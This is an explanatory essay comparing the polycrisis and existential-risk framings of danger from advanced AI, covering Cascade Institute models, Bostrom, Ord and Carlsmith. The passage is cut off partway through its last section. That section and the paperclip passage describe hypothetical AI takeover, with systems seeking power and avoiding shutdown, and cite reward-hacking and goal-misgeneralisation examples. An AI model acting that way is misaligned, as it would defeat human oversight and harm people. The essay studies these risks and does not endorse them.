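# Polycrisis and Existential Risk: Two Framings of the Danger from Advanced AI

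## What do "polycrisis" and "existential risk" mean when applied to AI?

Researchers use the concepts of polycrisis and existential risk to describe the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A polycrisis is a set of crises in several systems, such as the economy, the climate and international security, whose causes and effects interact so that their combined harm differs from the sum of their separate harms and usually exceeds it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some researchers raise the dilution objection, that treating AI as one crisis among many takes attention and money away from the danger that a misaligned AI, one with goals nobody intended, destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Others make the correction claim, that the polycrisis framing corrects a focus on single abrupt events, which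 misses chains of failure and slowly accumulating harms.

### Polycrisis

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, two theorists of complexity, coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. They thought the vital problem of the age was how the planet's many problems and antagonisms were connected, so it was a mistake to look for a single most vital one. In 2013, the sustainability scholar Mark Swilling used the word for interactions between crises in the global political economy that multiply their overall impact. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, brought it into European politics in the same decade. He had dealt with the fallout of the financial crash and the euro crisis in Greece and, according to The Irish Times' *World View* (2022), linked them to the Syrian war, refugee migration and Brexit.

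The economic historian Adam Tooze brought the word "polycrisis" to a much larger audience after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (Tooze, 2022), his Financial Times column that October, described shocks of different kinds that interact to make the whole worse than the sum of the parts. In January 2023, the word came up throughout the panel discussions at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The World Economic Forum (2023) used it for the way Covid-19, Russia's war in Ukraine, climate change, energy shortages and the rising cost of living were affecting one another. Neither Juncker's list nor the Forum's includes AI.

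The word "polycrisis" spread faster than agreement on its meaning. Much of the later scholarship starts from a definition by researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian centre that studies interacting crises. The 2024 version defines a global polycrisis as a "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that will "significantly degrade humanity's prospects".

A *crisis* here is a sudden event, or series of events, that significantly harms many people's wellbeing in a fairly short time. Rising inequality is a stress rather than a crisis, meaning a slow pressure that weakens a system until a fast trigger sets off a crisis. Slavery, despite the suffering it caused, was not a crisis in this sense because it was a stable arrangement that lasted for centuries.

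*Global systems* are collections of connected elements that span nearly all of humanity or the planet. The Cascade researchers distinguish eight by function and admit that the boundaries are hard to draw.

The crises in a polycrisis must be *causally entangled*, so an earthquake and an unrelated bank failure in the same week do not qualify. Crises can become entangled by sharing a trigger, as when Russia's invasion and the sanctions that followed set off crises in both the energy and food systems. One crisis can also feed another. The pandemic deepened inequality, and government spending in response helped to trigger inflation. The claim is that the combined harm from entangled crises differs from the sum of the harms each would cause alone, and is usually larger. The Cascade researchers infer that governments cannot resolve such crises one at a time.

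The last part, the degrading of humanity's prospects, sets the threshold of harm, which the researchers deliberately left vague so that later work could refine it. The threshold was far higher in the institute's earlier definition, from April 2022. That version, quoted on the P2P Foundation's *Polycrisis* page, referred to three or more interacting systemic risks that could cause a runaway failure of natural and social systems and degrade humanity's prospects "irreversibly and catastrophically". The 2024 version replaced risks with crises and irreversible damage with significant damage. A polycrisis in the 2022 sense would be a future disaster, and nearly an existential one, but the Cascade researchers argue that the world is already in a polycrisis in the 2024 sense.

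### Existential risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" at the start of the century. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently cripple its potential. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, though extremely horrible, because humanity could recover from them.

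AI has been part of the discussion of existential risk from the beginning. Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability, and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

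A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) explained why this box deserves special treatment. Bostrom drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that, contrary to what most people think, the difference between the last two is greater than the difference between the first two, because only the third outcome also removes all the generations that would have followed. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

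Because of sums like this, some researchers think that diverting even a little effort from extinction risks would do great harm. The sums also rest on contestable ethics. Bostrom assumed that value adds up across people and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person would exist anyway. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction may not be enormously bad under theories where an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people. The philosopher Toby Ord brought the subject to general readers with his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but he said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that the argument from huge numbers had always struck him as "a bit like a trick". He preferred to offer several independent reasons for concern, including the fate of the people alive at the time and a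 duty to pass on what earlier generations built.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) simplifies Bostrom's definition. It defines an existential catastrophe as whatever destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the chance that this happens. Bostrom had divided existential risks into four classes, some of which depend on whether humanity reaches the technological maturity he thought possible. Ord uses three, based on the kind of future humanity would be locked into.

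- **Extinction** leaves a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse** leaves humans without civilisation. Greaves gives the case of a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced society.
- **Unrecoverable dystopia** leaves civilisation standing in a terrible form, as when a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

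The second and third of these apply only if the outcome is unrecoverable, which is hard to establish. Bostrom noted in 2013 that even a complete collapse of civilisation would probably end in rebuilding, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. It is also hard to establish that a dystopia would be permanent. Greaves observes that someone writing shortly after an AI-assisted seizure of the world could not be certain that the regime would last.

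*Global catastrophic risk* has a lower threshold than existential risk. It is the risk of a catastrophic worldwide loss of life and wellbeing, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, but usage varies considerably. The Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, may have reached that mark, though Ord notes that civilisation did not collapse. Resilience's *The global polycrisis reflects a civilizational crisis that calls for systemic alternatives* (2023) cites an alternative threshold of ten million deaths, just over 0.1% of people now alive, or ten trillion dollars of damage.

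*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system breaks down because failures spread through its connections, as they did through the banks in 2008. The definition doesn't specify a death toll. Unlike a polycrisis, systemic risk refers to harm that is still potential, and it can involve only one or two systems. A single hazard can fall under several of these headings. A full-scale nuclear war would certainly be a global catastrophe, but Ord guesses that humanity would survive it.

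### Misalignment, superintelligence and takeover

The existential worry about AI combines three ideas. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious person wants. *Superintelligence* is AI that surpasses human intelligence, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI comparable to human intelligence. *Takeover* means that AI systems seize control of society against human wishes.

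A misaligned AI would also have to be powerful to take over, since a weak system with the wrong goals can do only limited damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out two theses that connect misalignment to takeover. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, which help with almost anything. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligence whose only task is to make paperclips. It gets rid of humans, without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable matter. The theses concern what is possible for an intelligent system and what would be useful to it. Whether the systems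 that companies actually build would behave this way is disputed.

### How the two concepts differ

The table sets the concepts side by side, with polycrisis in the Cascade Institute's 2024 sense.

| | Polycrisis | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Several entangled crises | One outcome, by whatever route |
| Harm threshold | Significant damage to humanity's prospects | Extinction, or a permanent loss on a similar scale |
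| Timing | Crises already under way | A catastrophe that may happen |
| Can one cause suffice? | It can start a polycrisis, but several systems must enter crisis | Yes |

The most important difference is that polycrisis describes a process and existential catastrophe an endpoint, so the first can lead to the second and the two are not rival hazards. The Cascade researchers write that an extreme polycrisis could kill a tenth to a quarter of humanity, bring down civilisation, or extinguish the species. Most polycrises never come close to this. The researchers also count the oil shocks and stagflation of the 1970s as a polycrisis, along with the financial, food and political troubles around 2008. Resilience used the 2022 definition, which includes irreversible and catastrophic harm, and could therefore present the global polycrisis as a way to understand what many people consider the most likely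 existential risk. Under the 2024 definition, that conclusion would need a separate argument.

One passage in Ord's book seems to make existential risk more distinct from polycrisis. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excluding combinations of events that are bad only when taken together. She takes this as typical of a literature that expects AI to destroy humanity abruptly. She proposes a second route, in which smaller harms erode society's resilience until some trigger brings it down. Her reading fits much of the writing on superintelligence, but it fits the definitions of existential risk less well. A decisive event can come at the end of a long decline, and Bostrom's original categories from 2002 include the "whimper", in which a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. The emphasis on sudden events comes from the scenarios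 researchers chose to study, not from the concept of existential risk itself.

The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) criticises annual risk reports for mixing up problems that could happen with problems that are happening. This difference in timing affects the evidence available for each framing. Economists can measure food prices and defaults during a polycrisis, but nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so anyone estimating its probability must reason from theory, analogy and the behaviour of weaker systems. The distinction is less sharp than it looks in the table, because some polycrisis scholars date a crisis from the moment when risk is high and rising and leaders must decide quickly. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the feared harm never arrived. For them, a polycrisis is a state of heightened risk, and it differs from existential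 risk only in scale and the number of systems involved.

On AI, people disagree most about the last row. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone within days would be an existential catastrophe, and it would not need a prior crisis in finance, food or diplomacy. People who think this is likely will see little use in studying how such crises interact, while those who think AI could do lasting damage only through fragile institutions will find it very useful.

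### Two uses of "polycrisis" in writing about AI

Writers who connect AI with polycrisis mean one of two things. In the older usage, AI is one part of a world polycrisis, alongside problems such as climate change and war. The investor George Soros took this furthest in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* (2023), which called AI the main source of the present polycrisis, ahead of climate change and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. His chief reasons were political, because he expected AI to help closed societies watch their citizens and to flood the 2024 elections with disinformation. He also repeated the warning of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machines smarter than people would soon learn that power is useful. Soros did describe some entanglement between problems, arguing that the rivalry between open and closed societies puts global rules for AI out of reach. But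 the essay mostly ranks separate problems, which does not amount to a polycrisis in the Cascade Institute's sense.

Such a list can include loss of control. World Literature Today's *From Climate Crisis to Polycrisis* discusses AI alongside inequality and raises the worry that AGI could change how society operates in ways humans could not control. Misaligned AI was slow to be included, though. In June 2023, Resilience listed fourteen risks commonly associated with polycrisis, and AI was not among them. The article mentioned "non-aligned AI" only afterwards, with supervolcanoes and asteroids, as a danger less often discussed in connection with polycrisis. This is one article's early reading of the literature, but it gives the dilution objection some support.

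In the newer usage, the polycrisis consists of harms caused by AI itself. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales explores a future in which AI brings disinformation, wider access to dangerous weapons, greater inequality and other harms. These interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the result is an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Bales claims only that this scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. He excludes AI takeover by assumption. Power stays spread among many human institutions, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit as the paperclip maker does. He presents the model as an addition to worries about takeover.

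Researchers have long treated many of the harms in this second kind of polycrisis as matters of AI ethics, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of AI's social harms, because hers were not "existentially serious". Bales and Kasirzadeh dispute this division because each argues that social harms can combine into an existential one.

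The dilution objection means something different for each usage. For Soros's, the concern is that AI has to share attention with climate change and war, and that money may leave AI safety altogether. For Bales's, funders and governments might turn from research on misalignment and takeover to disinformation, inequality and concentrated power, even if AI as a whole gets no less attention.

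## How does polycrisis research analyse AI, and is the concept precise enough?

Polycrisis researchers mostly treat AI as a source of pressure on the systems people depend on, such as the economy, government and the energy supply. Their work is much more useful for understanding how AI might help cause a financial or political crisis than how an AI with unintended goals might end humanity. Much of this work comes from the Cascade Institute, founded by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon.

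### How a crisis starts and spreads

The institute's model begins with a single system in equilibrium. Feedbacks inside the system keep it within its normal range, as when a market corrects an inflated price. The researchers picture the system as a ball in a basin that rolls back towards the bottom after everyday disturbances.

Stresses build up over years or decades and weaken these feedbacks, so the basin becomes shallower. A trigger, lasting from seconds to weeks, then pushes the ball over the rim. A crisis needs both stresses and a trigger. The Cascade Institute warns against "trigger fixation", citing leaders who blamed Canada's 2023 wildfires on lightning and campfires while ignoring the stresses that made the fires so destructive.

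The crisis lasts as long as the system is out of its basin and harming many people. It ends when the system settles, either in its old basin or in a new one, which may be better or worse. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses were complex cross-holdings between large banks and a growing trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing. The trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Central banks ended the crisis with rescues and very low interest rates, and the world economy settled into a decade of weak growth.

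A polycrisis requires links between systems, and the researchers distinguish six.

| Link between systems | Example |
|---|---|
| Both systems share a stress | An ageing population raises health costs and shrinks the workforce |
| Both systems share a trigger | Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy and food |
| Stresses feed each other | Families who spend most of their income on food cannot pay for education, so they stay poor and hungry |
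| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Climate heating brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, and a virus jumps across |
| A crisis in one system adds a stress or trigger to another | Government spending during the pandemic helped to trigger inflation |
| Two crises alter each other's course | War diverts money from climate policy, and extreme weather sharpens conflicts over resources |

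The researchers worry most about links that form a loop, because each crisis then keeps worsening the other. In one of their examples, economic turmoil brings to power nationalist leaders who cut their countries off from world trade, which deepens the turmoil. They offer the six links as a "grammar" for forming hypotheses, so anyone who draws an arrow between two crises still has to investigate whether the first caused the second.

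### An AI example: paying for data centres

The financing of data centres fits the model well, though there is evidence for only some of the links. Collins (2026), in *AI and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, described what the model would call stresses. Financial firms increasingly depend on AI systems and a few American cloud companies, and they have a lot of money in markets driven by AI, whose growth could run into shortages of energy and water. One leading AI developer, Anthropic, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

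AI shares fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

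In the model's terms, the election could be the trigger and the doubts about money the stress. In June, the Cascade Institute's (2026) summary of Collins's paper had suggested that events around data centres could prompt regulatory action, change market sentiment and lead investors to revalue assets. The November fall seems to partly match this, since investors seem to have reacted to the prospect of restrictions. But press accounts of investors' worries cannot show how much each one contributed to the fall.

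| Link | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubts about financing and returns lowered AI shares | Fall observed; cause inferred from press accounts |
| The election result lowered AI shares | Fall observed; cause inferred from press accounts |
| Building for AI raised American economic growth | Observed for the third quarter |
| Lower share prices cut the building of data centres, and so growth | Conjecture |
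| Losses spread to banks and then to politics | Conjecture |
| Less building relieves electricity grids | Conjecture |

Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributed an upward revision of the growth figure to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by AI. A drop in that investment can reasonably be expected to reduce growth, but these figures predate the November fall in share prices. It is also unclear whether that fall counts as a crisis in the institute's sense, which requires sudden and significant harm to many people. Lower share prices would have to affect jobs, pensions or bank lending to cause such harm.

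This chain of events doesn't depend on what goals AI systems have. A rush to build too many railways could also produce it. The example therefore supports the claim that AI can contribute to a polycrisis, but it provides very little evidence about misalignment.

### AI as one of fourteen stresses

The Cascade Institute's 2025 report on global stresses lists 14 of them, acting on nine systems. The last on the list is the "propagation of artificial intelligence". It originates in infrastructure, where companies are handing critical services to systems that are opaque and increasingly autonomous, and it affects five other systems:

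- In the economy, AI displaces workers and widens inequality.
- In world order, it feeds an arms race and gives terrorists and criminals new capabilities.
- In social order and governance, it spreads misinformation and helps governments to watch their citizens.
- In energy, it raises demand. The report expects the electricity use of data centres to grow by 160% by 2030.
- In food, it competes with farms for water, which data centres use for cooling.

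The report discusses existential risk in one sentence, which states that AI creates "non-negligible existential risks" through either an abrupt catastrophe or cumulative processes, and cites Kasirzadeh. It does not explain how either would happen. Its suggested indicators include the Future of Life Institute's index of safety efforts at seven AI companies, so it does encourage readers to watch what developers are doing about safety.

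The report lists six systems that AI affects, which ties AI with climate heating, changes in energy supply and ideological polarisation for the highest count. The report says that the count measures breadth, not severity. It would also be a poor guide to extinction risk. Health is not among the six systems, even though the report mentions terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and a misaligned AI that killed everyone would affect all nine systems.

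The category of stress also suits some AI dangers better than others. Job losses and misinformation accumulate over years, but a takeover might not, so it would look more like a trigger or the crisis itself. The model could still cover a takeover, because the researchers allow the last increment of a stress to act as a trigger, as when a little more warming tips an ice sheet into collapse. AI systems that slowly became more capable could cross a threshold in the same way, though the report does not develop this idea.

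Other writers on AI and polycrisis have similar priorities. *Position* (2026), which calls for AI design centred on the planet, describes material pathways such as energy use and mining, and informational ones such as faster decisions and the synchronisation of systems. Synchronisation resembles what the Cascade researchers call homogenisation, in which similar components share the same weakness. If most banks relied on the same few AI models, a single flaw could affect them all at once, even if it had nothing to do with an AI's goals.

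### The Polycrisis Core Model

The institute's most ambitious project is a model of the world in 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2.5, which divides the world into 11 systems. Five are social (the economy, type of government, world order, inequality and conflict) and six are material (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology). Each system has three to five possible states, for a total of 45. Health, for instance, can have a low, medium or high burden of disease. A scenario combines one state from each system, which gives 4.05 million possible scenarios.

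To find out which scenarios could last, the team uses cross-impact balance analysis, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle pioneered in the early 2000s. The team scores each state's effect on every state of every other system from −3 to +3, using negative scores when it inhibits the other state and positive scores when it promotes it. The 45 states require 1,832 scores, including zeros. The scores for one state's effects on another system must add up to zero, so a scorer who judges that widespread state failure would promote a fragmented world order must also judge that it would inhibit some other kind of order.

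The calculation is simple. Suppose a scenario puts system i in state x<sub>i</sub>, and let c(x<sub>i</sub>, s) be the score for that state's effect on state s of system j. The total for s is

T<sub>j</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> c(x<sub>i</sub>, s).

The scenario is consistent if, in every system, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario. This means that the combined influence of the other systems does not push any system towards a different state.

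*Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes an example scenario with three systems, in which system 1 is in state B, system 2 is in state A and system 3 is in state C.

| Effect of | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2A | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Total | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

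System 2 is already in A, which has the higher total. System 1 is in B, although the influence of the other systems gives A a higher total, 3 against −3. System 3 is in C, although A has a higher total, 2 against 0. The gap is larger in system 1, so the procedure moves system 1 to A and recalculates the totals. C now has the highest total in system 3, so all three systems match their totals and the scenario is consistent.

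Homer-Dixon calls the consistent scenarios attractors, because this procedure eventually leads most other scenarios to one of them. Version 2.5 has 11 attractors, nine of which are so alike that the team groups them as "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, authoritarianism and violence.

| Outcome in version 2.5 | Scenarios drawn in | State of information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline (nine attractors) | About 3,039,000 | Unmanaged rollout in four, limited in three, managed in two |
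| Mad Max (general collapse) | About 540,000 | Limited rollout |
| Hope (democracy, low violence, guided growth) | About 11,000 | Managed rollout |

The one good outcome includes a managed rollout of technology, but managing the rollout does not guarantee that outcome. The two declining futures with a managed rollout both include international war.

An attractor's size does not measure its probability. The procedure counts every combination of states once, however far-fetched, so a future that draws in three million scenarios is not 300 times as likely as one that draws in ten thousand. The sizes also vary a good deal between versions. The Hope attractor drew in about 52,000 scenarios in version 3.0 and, according to Homer-Dixon's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (2026), about 67,000 by August 2026. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a report on one of his talks, gave a figure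 of 100,000. In that talk, Homer-Dixon called the model "somewhat crude" and said that the rules for moving between scenarios affect the outcomes. The existence of a small good attractor seems a more reliable result than any estimate of its size.

The scores come from expert judgement, which can draw on published research, consultations with experts and "experienced estimation", according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. The team admits that its members' values influence the scores, but expects the errors to be largely unbiased, so that scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. Errors the whole team shares, such as a mistaken view of how fast AI will develop, will not cancel out.

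As one check, the team had Anthropic's AI system Claude produce its own scores. Homer-Dixon reports that 40% were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. Claude's version had six attractors, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope, while the team's had ten. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Claude learned from much of the same literature as the team, and on a seven-point scale two scores will often fall within a point of each other by chance.

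### Could the model represent misaligned AI?

In the model, the rollout of information technology can only be limited, managed or unmanaged. No state represents an AI takeover, and no combination of states represents extinction. Even under "nonocracy", the worst type of government, central states have failed but there are still people left to govern. Misalignment could be one of the dangers of an unmanaged rollout, but the model would then treat it exactly like misinformation or job losses. The August 2026 version has an attractor called "High-tech Autocracy", which sounds closer to the lasting dictatorships that count as existential catastrophes, but an autocracy is still a human government.

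The team intends the model to be open, so other researchers could add a state for takeover, but three features of the method would cause problems.

First, the model calculates a state's total only from the other ten systems, so it leaves out effects within a system. If an AI took over because of a flaw in its training, the cause would lie inside information technology. The model could represent the arms race or the weak government that made developers careless, but not the technical failure itself.

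The scores also measure confidence more than size of effect. A mild effect the team is sure of gets a 3, while a devastating effect it is unsure of might get a 1. The team enters a zero both when it expects no effect and when it is too uncertain to judge. This is a sensible way to look for likely futures but a bad way to look for unlikely disasters, and many researchers who worry about misaligned AI do so because the harm would be enormous even if the probability is low.

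This doesn't show that the Cascade researchers think takeover is impossible. Their team includes Luke Kemp, who studies extreme global risks at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But the Cascade Institute's public comments on AI have a similar emphasis to its model. Its *Polycrisis Core Model* page links to an article on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with the lesson that "the most imminent threat is chaos and lack of accountability".

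### Anthropocene traps

Misaligned AI is more prominent in a second framework, from the Stockholm Resilience Centre. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) starts from evolutionary traps, in which behaviour that once helped an animal now harms it. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because it resembles their food. The researchers ask whether industrial societies are making similar mistakes on a global scale. They define an Anthropocene trap as something that starts out useful, harms human wellbeing or might do so in future, and has a mechanism that makes it hard to escape.

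They found 14 such traps through seminars, questionnaires and workshops between 2020 and 2022. Five are global: simplification, growth for its own sake, overshooting the planet's limits, division between nations, and contagion. Five come from technology: infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, existential technology, technological autonomy and misinformation. The other four are structural: short-term thinking, overconsumption, disconnection from nature, and the loss of local social ties.

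The trap of technological autonomy is that reliance on automation can backfire "if systems become misaligned to human needs". The researchers used AI and robotics as its indicator and judged it to be growing. GEDB's *Evolutionary traps for humanity* (2024), a news item from one of the research programmes involved, calls it "misaligned artificial intelligence". The trap is broader than misalignment as AI safety researchers use the word, since people could come to depend on machines that serve them badly but pursue no goals of their own. But permanence makes this trap hard to escape, and permanence is also central to existential risk.

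The researchers placed all but two of the traps in an advanced phase, and technological autonomy was one of the exceptions. Their assessment predates recent advances in AI agents, so it may well be out of date. Globaia's *Anthropocene Traps*, an interactive guide to the study, lists technological autonomy among four "hub" traps. If societies dealt with these, several other traps could ease too.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* applies all 14 traps to AI and asks whether the technology is "fueling or fighting flames". It concludes that AI does both. AI can help people to gather information, use resources efficiently and study ecosystems. It can also intensify four of the dynamics:

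- the pursuit of growth at the expense of wellbeing
- dependence on infrastructure that is costly to abandon
- arms races in technology
- people's disconnection from the natural world

The preprint traces this ambivalence to the institutions, economic structures and norms in which AI is embedded, and recommends political reform and greater resilience. Its abstract does not mention loss of control or misalignment, which is surprising because technological autonomy is one of the 14 traps. This suggests that people using a polycrisis framework may emphasise other things even when the framework can include misaligned AI.

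### Criticisms of the concept

The Cascade researchers accept much of the criticism that "polycrisis" is vague. In 2024 they called it a buzzword with little content, and agreed that it is of little use if it means any coincidence of crises or all the world's ills. In response, Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon precisely defined terms such as crisis, stress and trigger in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (2024).

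The definitions rule some things out, but they do not make the theory easy to test. Every disaster follows some long-term trend and some recent event, so researchers can nearly always identify a stress and a trigger afterwards. The institute reasonably says that stresses, unlike triggers, can be tracked in advance, but a test would have to measure stresses first and then check whether more stressed systems collapse after smaller shocks. Nobody yet has the long series of data needed to do this for AI.

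The columnist Andreas Kluth objects that polycrisis is nothing new, because the world has been through intersecting crises before. The Cascade researchers accept the precedents but argue that the present situation differs in two ways: the world is much more connected, and human activity is pushing the climate and ecosystems far from their earlier equilibria. Air freight rose sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and the value of trade in goods rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. These facts support the claim that the situation is new better than they show the need for a new word, since "systemic risk" already covers failures that spread through connections. The researchers' best answer is that polycrisis refers to harm that has already begun in several systems at once.

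The political economist Farwa Sial argues that talk of polycrisis hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's problems. This is not quite fair to the Cascade researchers, who blame "neoliberal arrangements" for making the world economy so uniform and tightly connected. The criticism applies better to their treatment of AI. The word "propagation" suggests that AI spreads by itself, when particular companies decide to build it and particular investors pay them to. People worried about misalignment have reason to share this complaint, because they too want to know who is making the decisions and who could stop.

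Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations, has described polycrisis arguments as neo-Malthusian, meaning that they put too much weight on population growth and scarce resources. The Cascade researchers say this misrepresents them, and their list of stresses, which includes polarisation, inequality, financial connections and AI, supports their objection. The list's entry on population concerns ageing and youthful societies, not total numbers. Drezner is right that polycrisis arguments resemble neo-Malthusian ones. Homer-Dixon places the Core Model in the tradition of World3, the 1972 computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, but criticises such models for neglecting social processes.

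Other critics deny that crises generally make one another worse, pointing out that crises often prompt invention and cooperation. The Cascade researchers allow for feedbacks that dampen a crisis but regard the ones that amplify it as the real danger. The Stockholm study seems to support them, since Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues found that 45% of the interactions between traps were reinforcing and only 3% dampening. But they chose the traps for being harmful and hard to escape, and relied on their own judgement to classify the interactions. A study that began with vaccines, treaties and safety standards would probably find more dampening. A financial crisis could reduce existential risk from AI if developers had less money to train dangerous systems, or increase it if they cut spending on safety first. The framework can represent both possibilities but does not show which is more likely.

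### Ranking extinction against lesser harms

The Cascade researchers' 2024 definition leaves the harm threshold open, so it can help to decide whether something is a polycrisis, but not how much worse one polycrisis is than another. An abrupt takeover by a single AI might not qualify, because a polycrisis must involve several crises.

The Core Model does have a scale, which illustrates the difficulty. Homer-Dixon gives each of a world's eleven states a wellbeing score from 0 to 4, so a world can score from 0 to 44. In version 3.0, the scores add up to 41 for the Hope attractor and 7 for the Mad Max attractor, including 2 for its limited rollout of technology. Falling from the flourishing world to the collapsed one therefore loses 34 points, while going on to extinction, which could not score below zero, loses at most 7 more. Parfit compared nuclear wars and reached the opposite view, that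 the final step to extinction is much worse. Nobody designed the scale to settle that question, but anyone who used it to set priorities would be rejecting Parfit's view.

The model of stresses and triggers has a related problem with permanence. In this model, a crisis ends when the system finds a new equilibrium. A dictatorship that could never fall and a world without people would both be equilibria, so, like slavery, neither would count as a crisis. The model would therefore exclude these outcomes because they are permanent, which is the same property that makes them existential catastrophes.

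I think researchers can use the framework to study how crises spread without deciding which outcome is worst, and it would be unfair to fault a causal model for lacking an ethical theory. But the institute also writes for governments and investors, who will use a list of the most significant stresses to decide what to watch. They need some idea of severity to make that decision.

*The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space*, a response to the Cascade researchers' work, recommends methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty. Analysts use these methods to find policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures, without having to agree on how probable each future is. The methods would suit AI takeover because its probability is hard to estimate. Analysts would still have to include takeover among the futures they test and decide how much weight to give an outcome that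 nobody survives.

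## Why do some researchers want misaligned AI treated apart from other crises?

Some researchers want misaligned AI treated apart from other crises mainly because they think an AI takeover could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and because they doubt that the measures that protect societies from wars, pandemics and financial crashes would stop it.

### The takeover argument

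The argument took its modern form in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later split it into explicit premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), so that readers could judge the probability of each. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. Some of these systems have goals that nobody intended.
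3. Those goals give the systems reason to gain power over people.
4. People fail to correct or stop the systems.
5. Humanity never regains control.

Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that even AI of roughly human intelligence could be dangerous. They add that AI might go far beyond that level once it can do AI research, because each improvement would then speed up the next.

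Unintended goals can arise because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system but train it by rewarding some outputs over others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes two ways this goes wrong. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an AI that was rewarded for scoring points in a racing game and learned to collect them by going in circles instead of finishing the race. Second, the reward may be right, but the system may learn the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

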